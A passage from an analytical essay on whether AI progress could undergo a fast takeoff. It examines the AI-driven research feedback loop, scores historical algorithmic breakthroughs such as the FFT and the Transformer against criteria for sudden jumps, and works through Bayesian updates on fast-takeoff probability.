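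The first quantity is the return to research, which the economists set to 1 because training efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much more productive research becomes when AI gains one point on Epoch AI's capability index. The third is how many points better algorithms add to that index, and the economists estimate that multiplying training efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if one point makes research about 15% more productive, since the product of the three quantities, 1 × 0.15 × 6.5, is then about 1.

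The economists have little direct evidence about the second quantity, so they use Anthropic's experience. Anthropic's released models gained 16 points between February 2025 and mid-2026. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI made programmers faster, but by March 2026 the median respondent in a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff estimated that they produced four times as much with AI as without it. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product about 0.56. On that estimate, the loop helps but cannot sustain itself.

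The conclusion could easily change. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI has guessed for all stages of training, the return to research is about 2.1 instead of 1. A gain of 7% per point would then be enough, and the 9% figure exceeds that. But Anthropic thinks its staff overestimated their gains. If AI had only doubled their output, the figure would be about 4% per point, which is too low with either return. The staff were also judging their own work, and a company's research can speed up by less than its staff's output if something else holds it back. Anthropic now finds that people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

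An average over 16 points also hides recent changes. If most of the productivity gain came from the last few points, the next one may add much more than 9%. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by its own coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. The economists think the loop is strengthening. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call the calculation very loose and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

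An acceleration could also stop soon after it starts, which the economists call a growth spurt. By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only a part of training that uses half the computation, it can at most halve the total. AI might also become much better at improving software without becoming much better at medicine, law or management. Algorithms would then improve rapidly while the economy grew at its usual rate.

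### A jump inside a feedback loop

A large discovery and a feedback loop could strengthen each other. Suppose AI does all the research, software would normally take a year to become twice as good, and a new algorithm makes it ten times better at once. The pace of progress after that depends on whether other improvements are as easy to find as before.

If it does, research becomes ten times faster and every later doubling takes a tenth of the time. With *r* at 1.5, the endless series of doublings that would have taken nearly five years takes about six months. With *r* at 0.7, progress still slows eventually, but the next doubling takes about five weeks, and it is 2.6 years before a doubling takes a year again. By then, software has improved more than 200-fold on top of the original jump. One discovery could therefore lead to several years of unusually fast progress even if the feedback loop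 is too weak to sustain itself.

The discovery might instead only bring forward gains that ordinary research would have reached later, leaving the harder ones to find. In that case, the next doubling still takes less than half as long as it would have without the discovery if *r* is 1.5, but 2.7 times as long if *r* is 0.7. A real breakthrough would probably fall between this case and the previous one. The Transformer replaced many possible improvements to older networks, but it also gave researchers a new design to improve.

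Feedback could also make jumps more frequent. If a discovery as important as the Transformer takes about ten years of work at the present rate, AI systems that did ten times as much useful research might make one every year. This depends on whether they can recognise promising ideas, which seems to be harder for them than improving code. Anthropic tested its models on 129 moments from real projects when a researcher had taken a poor direction. Another AI judged that Mythos Preview suggested a better next step 64% of the time. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

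A new way of learning that needed far less computation could weaken the main objection to the feedback model, because experiments would no longer compete for scarce chips. If both training and running AI took a hundredth of the computation, a company could run a hundred times as many AI researchers and experiments in its existing data centres.

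## How far the record should move a belief in fast takeoff

A feedback loop could produce a fast takeoff without any large discovery, so the history of algorithms is evidence only about the part of the forecast that depends on sudden jumps. We can estimate how far this history should change the forecast by counting the candidates that qualify and comparing how likely that count would be if jumps were common with how likely it would be if they were rare.

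### The candidates side by side

In this table, "likely" means a probable pass, "doubtful" means a probable fail, and a dash means that the criterion doesn't apply.

| Candidate | Growth | Speed-up | Single advance | Trend | Economic impact | Viability (weaker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen's method | Yes | No | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| ORION | Unclear | No | No | No | No | No |
| FFT | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Likely | Doubtful | Yes |
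| Multigrid | Yes | No | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Simplex method | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Interior-point methods | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Doubtful | Unclear |
| CPLEX 6.5 | Likely | No | No | No | Unclear | Likely |
| GPU linear solvers | Unclear | Unclear | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Logic solvers | Yes | Unclear | Doubtful | Unclear | Doubtful | Likely |
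| Public-key cryptography | – | – | Likely | Unclear | No | Yes |
| MP3 | No | No | No | No | No | Only for audio compression as a whole |
| Bitcoin | – | No | Yes | Unclear | Doubtful | Yes |
| Transformer | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Chinchilla rule | Yes | No | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Human feedback | Unclear | Unclear | Doubtful | Unclear | Likely | Yes |
| Reasoning models | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | Likely | Likely |
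| DeepSeek-V3 | Unclear | No | No | No | Unclear | No |

None of the 17 speed-ups clearly made typical problems a hundred times faster to solve. Eight meet or probably meet the test for growth, and seven meet or probably meet the test for being a single advance. Only the FFT probably beat the earlier trend by ten years, and only human feedback and reasoning models probably earned enough money soon enough.

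No candidate would qualify even if every "unclear" counted as a pass, because each has a "no" or a "doubtful" under at least one of the five main criteria. The FFT, the Transformer and human feedback come closest, with one "doubtful" each and no outright "no".

Other readers may set the bar lower. The next table gives the count for three readings of the criteria.

| Reading | Speed-up | Time to reach $1 billion a year | Growth, single advance and trend | Candidates that pass |
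|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100-fold | 4 years | Required | None |
| Middling | 30-fold | 10 years | Required | 1: the Transformer |
| Lenient | 10-fold for some real users | No limit | Not required | 6: the FFT, interior-point methods, CPLEX 6.5, the Transformer, human feedback and reasoning models |

The Transformer passes the middling reading only if it is compared with the LSTM and the earlier trend includes only hardware. The FFT fails because its large revenues came too late, and human feedback fails because it took several steps over five years. Some of the six passes on the lenient reading are also generous. For example, nobody has a full account of what CPLEX 6.5 saved its users. A reader who accepts any algorithm that made a new activity possible can add five more: the simplex method, logic solvers, public-key cryptography, audio compression and Bitcoin.

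### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured them. Suppose jumps are either common, and 10% of economically important algorithm families have had one, or rare, and only 0.5% have. Someone who considers the two equally likely checks 30 families and has a 70% chance of noticing a jump in any family that had one.

If jumps are common, each family has a 7% chance of producing a case that the searcher notices. The chance of finding none in 30 families is

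(1 − 0.10 × 0.7)^30 = 0.93^30 ≈ 0.11.

If jumps are rare, it is

(1 − 0.005 × 0.7)^30 = 0.9965^30 ≈ 0.90.

Finding nothing is therefore about eight times more probable if jumps are rare than if they are not. This likelihood ratio raises the probability that jumps are rare from 50% to 89%.

A belief about jumps is not yet a belief about takeoff. Suppose the searcher would give fast takeoff a 50% chance if jumps were common and a 30% chance if they were rare. Before the search, the overall probability is halfway between these, at 40%. Afterwards it is

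0.11 × 50% + 0.89 × 30% ≈ 32%.

So evidence that favours one hypothesis eight to one lowers the belief in fast takeoff by only eight percentage points.

The probability of finding exactly one clear case is about 0.26 if jumps are common and 0.095 if they are rare. Finding exactly one therefore makes it 73% likely that jumps are common and raises the belief in fast takeoff to about 45%. A second case would raise that belief to nearly 50%, the maximum on these assumptions, because fast takeoff has only a 50% chance even if jumps are common.

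### What the result depends on

Each row of the next table changes one assumption. All of them start from a 40% belief in fast takeoff.

| Assumption changed | Belief after finding no case | Belief after finding one clear case |
|---|---|---|
| None (the example above) | 32% | 45% |
| 11 families checked, not 30 | 36% | 48% |
| 100 families checked | 30% | 30% |
| 30% chance of noticing a jump, not 70% | 36% | 48% |
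| "Common" means 3% of families, not 10% | 37% | 46% |
| Fast takeoff has probability 60% if jumps are common, 20% if rare | 24% | 49% |
| Fast takeoff has probability 42% if jumps are common, 38% if rare | 38% | 41% |

The last two rows, which change the link between past jumps and takeoff, give the largest and smallest drops in belief. The strength of that link limits how much any search can lower the belief. With the original link, even a perfect search of every algorithm ever written could not bring the belief below 30%.

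The row for 100 families shows that a single case can count against fast takeoff. If jumps were common, a search that large should find about seven, so finding only one suggests they are rare.

Separating the routes to a fast takeoff helps in choosing the link. Suppose the routes that need no jump, such as the feedback loop, have a 28% chance of producing one, and a jump at the critical moment has a 30% chance of doing so if jumps are common and a 3% chance if they are rare. If the two kinds of route are independent, the chance of a fast takeoff is about 50% when jumps are common (1 − 0.72 × 0.70) and about 30% when they are rare (1 − 0.72 × 0.97), as in the example.

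But 30% is probably too high for the jump route, because the jump has to come at the right time. If 10% of families have had a jump in about 50 years, each family has a 0.2% chance per year. An AI project that depends on ten such families would then have about a 10% chance of a jump during a critical five years. If jumps are rare, the chance is 0.5%. Fast takeoff then has a probability of about 35% if jumps are common and 28% if they are rare, and finding no case in 30 families lowers the belief from 32% to 29%. The timing argument is weaker if AI systems can fit decades of research into those five years.

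How much the record should move a belief in fast takeoff also depends on how strictly one reads the criteria. A lenient reader finds more cases but should learn less from each, because a tenfold gain that takes thirty years to make money is little evidence about whether AI could transform the world without warning.

The candidates cover 11 separate problems. With that number and the original link between jumps and takeoff, a reader with a strict definition of a jump would lower their belief in fast takeoff from 40% to 36%. A middling reader, who counts the Transformer, would raise it to 48%, or to 44% if fast takeoff is 45% likely when these smaller jumps are common and 35% likely when they aren't. A lenient reader has enough cases to be practically sure that such jumps are common, but if those two probabilities are 42% and 38%, the belief rises only to 42%. Changing the definition of a jump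 can therefore turn a small decrease in the belief into a small increase.

### How common jumps could still be

A search that finds nothing still puts an upper limit on how common jumps are. Let *f* be the share of families with a jump that a searcher would notice. The largest *f* that leaves a 5% chance of finding none in 30 families satisfies

(1 − *f*)^30 = 0.05,

which gives *f* ≈ 9.5%, or about 10%. If *f* were any higher, a search of this size would come up empty less than one time in twenty, which is what "95% confidence" means here. Since the searcher notices only 70% of jumps, the limit on the share of families that have had one is 9.5% / 0.7, or about 14%.

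The 30 empty results make the "common" hypothesis, that 10% of important families have jumps, less likely than the "rare" one, but they can't rule it out.

The 11 problems behind the scorecards give a much higher limit. They are matrix multiplication, delivery routing, Fourier transforms, equations on grids, linear programs, integer programs, logic problems, key exchange, audio compression, shared payment records and AI training. Finding no strict case among them gives a limit of 24%, or 34% after allowing for missed jumps. On their own, these cases rule out little more than jumps in over a third of important problems.

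### Mistakes in reading the record

These limits assume a random sample, but people suggested the candidates because they looked promising. If the suggestions were good, finding nothing among them is stronger evidence than finding nothing in a random sample, because the problems nobody suggested should be even less likely to contain a jump. Suppose there are another 100 important families, and there was a 10% chance that somebody would have noticed a jump in any given one. Including them raises the likelihood ratio from about 2 for the 11 problems alone to between 5 and 6. But people tend to suggest famous algorithms, which are not always economically important.

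A judge can also change the criteria after seeing the cases. When a case nearly qualifies, a judge who doubts that jumps happen is tempted to add a condition, and one who believes in them is tempted to make an exception. The hundredfold figure and the exclusion of Strassen's method date from the 2018 exchange, but the $1 billion and four-year criteria do not, and some of the verdicts depend on each of them.

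Requiring candidates to pass all five criteria also makes an empty list likely before any are checked. If a candidate had a 40% chance of passing each criterion, independently of the others, it would have about a 1% chance of passing all five. There would then be an 84% chance that none of 17 such candidates passed all five. An empty list is informative only if people who believe jumps are common would have expected some candidates to pass all five.

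The calculation also treats the families as independent, but they aren't. Integer solvers run linear solvers at every step, the five AI advances all concern training similar networks, and every field benefited from the same hardware improvements. If 30 families provide only as much information as 10 independent ones, the likelihood ratio drops from 8 to 2, and the belief in fast takeoff falls to about 37% instead of 32%.

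Old algorithms may be a poor guide to AI, which may have more room for improvement and can use discoveries sooner. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that the old record is no evidence about AI should make only half the change, from 40% to 36%. AI's own record is more relevant but very short. In the 14 years since AlexNet, the Transformer is the only advance of its size. At 95% confidence, one such advance in 14 years is compatible with an average wait between them of about two and a half years to over 500 years.

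Christiano said in 2018 that he was "not aware of" any economically significant example, which is weaker than saying that there are none. If an informed person has a 20% chance of remembering a jump that happened, recalling none across 30 families gives a likelihood ratio of less than 2. If a careful search has a 70% chance of finding such a jump, finding none gives a ratio of 8. Even a careful search can miss secret jumps, and some verdicts may be wrong. If the FFT, the Transformer and human feedback each have a 10% chance of being a true example, there is about a 27% chance that at least one is. Taking this into account raises the final belief in the worked example from 32% to about 36%.

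Mistakes in the other direction can reverse the update. The claim that UPS saved $2.55 billion a year with better algorithms looked like a strong case, but its arithmetic did not hold up. Suppose a searcher wrongly accepts a jump in 2% of families. Thirty families would then produce 0.6 false cases on average, so one apparent success would be unsurprising even if jumps were rare. On the example's other assumptions, finding exactly one would lower the belief in fast takeoff from 40% to 37%, instead of raising it to 45%.

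Finally, people can count the same evidence twice. Someone who already doubts fast takeoff because they know of no sudden algorithmic jumps has already lowered their belief for at least part of this evidence, so they should lower it further only to the extent that the search went beyond what they knew.

### Christiano's own rule

Christiano said that common examples would probably change his view a lot, while a single one would change it a bit. These statements are consistent if he initially thought common jumps were very unlikely. Suppose he gave a 5% chance that jumps were common, and being sure that they were would raise his probability of fast takeoff by 40 percentage points. In a search of 30 families, finding one clear case would leave that probability about 5 points higher than finding none, and finding two would leave it about 30 points higher. These figures are not his, but they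 show how the second case could matter much more than the first.

In a 2021 discussion, he put fast takeoff at about 30% and the more extreme version that Yudkowsky expects at 10–20%. He did not consider these figures especially confident, because he gave similar probabilities to several other strange futures. He gave them three years after he had asked for examples without getting a clear one. An empty list should lower his 30% only slightly, since he had expected it.

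The example would probably change Yudkowsky's belief even less, because he sees a weak link between past algorithmic jumps and takeoff. If he put the chance of fast takeoff at 90% given common jumps and 88% otherwise, no result from this search could change his estimate by more than two percentage points.

### What base rates can support

AI Impacts searched much more broadly for jumps in technology, and it treats their frequency only as a baseline that people should adjust using evidence specific to AI. The circumstances of past jumps are part of that evidence. For instance, people who expect a jump in AI because the work is conceptual can check whether conceptual fields have had more jumps than others. So far, the record of algorithms offers little support for that argument.

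In the group's data, 32% of the 38 trends contained at least one large, robust jump, worth a century or more of progress. That figure is a suitable baseline for whether a technology will ever have such a jump. The baseline for a jump during a short takeoff is much lower, because these jumps occurred only about once per thousand years of each trend, which makes the chance in any particular five years about 0.5%.

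Both figures also describe single measures of progress, such as the height of buildings, rather than the world economy. A fast takeoff could happen without a century-sized jump in any such measure.

### Rare jumps with very large effects

Some critics of Christiano reply that the frequency of jumps is the wrong measure, because a few inventions account for much of technology's total effect, and an investor who is right about the other 99% can still lose everything. Data from AI Impacts partly support this. Large, robust jumps happened rarely, but they accounted for 14% of all progress in an average trend, and 38% in trends that had at least one.

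Jumps can also come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. The superconductor that broke the temperature record in 1987 was 140 years ahead of the trend, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. If a discovery in AI had a similar effect, the faster progress afterwards might matter more than the jump itself.

A small sample can also easily miss rare events. If 1% of important algorithm families have had a jump, a perfect search of 30 families would find no jumps about 74% of the time. One critic compared economic arguments about AI to arguing that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could not destroy the world because it cost too small a share of world output. A collider's danger depends on physics, and past spending on other projects is not evidence about it. Christiano answered that he was predicting fairly continuous progress in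 AI, not that AI would be safe or that its risks would appear gradually.

People should prepare for a larger effect at a lower probability, though its size doesn't make it more probable. A precaution that is useful only in a fast takeoff is worth taking if it costs less than its benefit in that case multiplied by the probability of a fast takeoff. Lowering that probability from 40% to 32% therefore changes the decision only for precautions that cost between 32% and 40% of that benefit. Those that cost less are still worth taking.

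Direct evidence about AI could easily outweigh the whole historical record. An observation that is eight or nine times more probable if a fast takeoff is coming than if one is not would raise a belief of 32% to about 80%. Physicists had evidence of that kind about nuclear weapons by 1939, when experiments showed that splitting a uranium nucleus releases neutrons that could split other nuclei. Christiano accepts that there were excellent reasons to expect a jump in explosives, but said in 2021 that he had not yet heard comparable reasons to expect one in AI.
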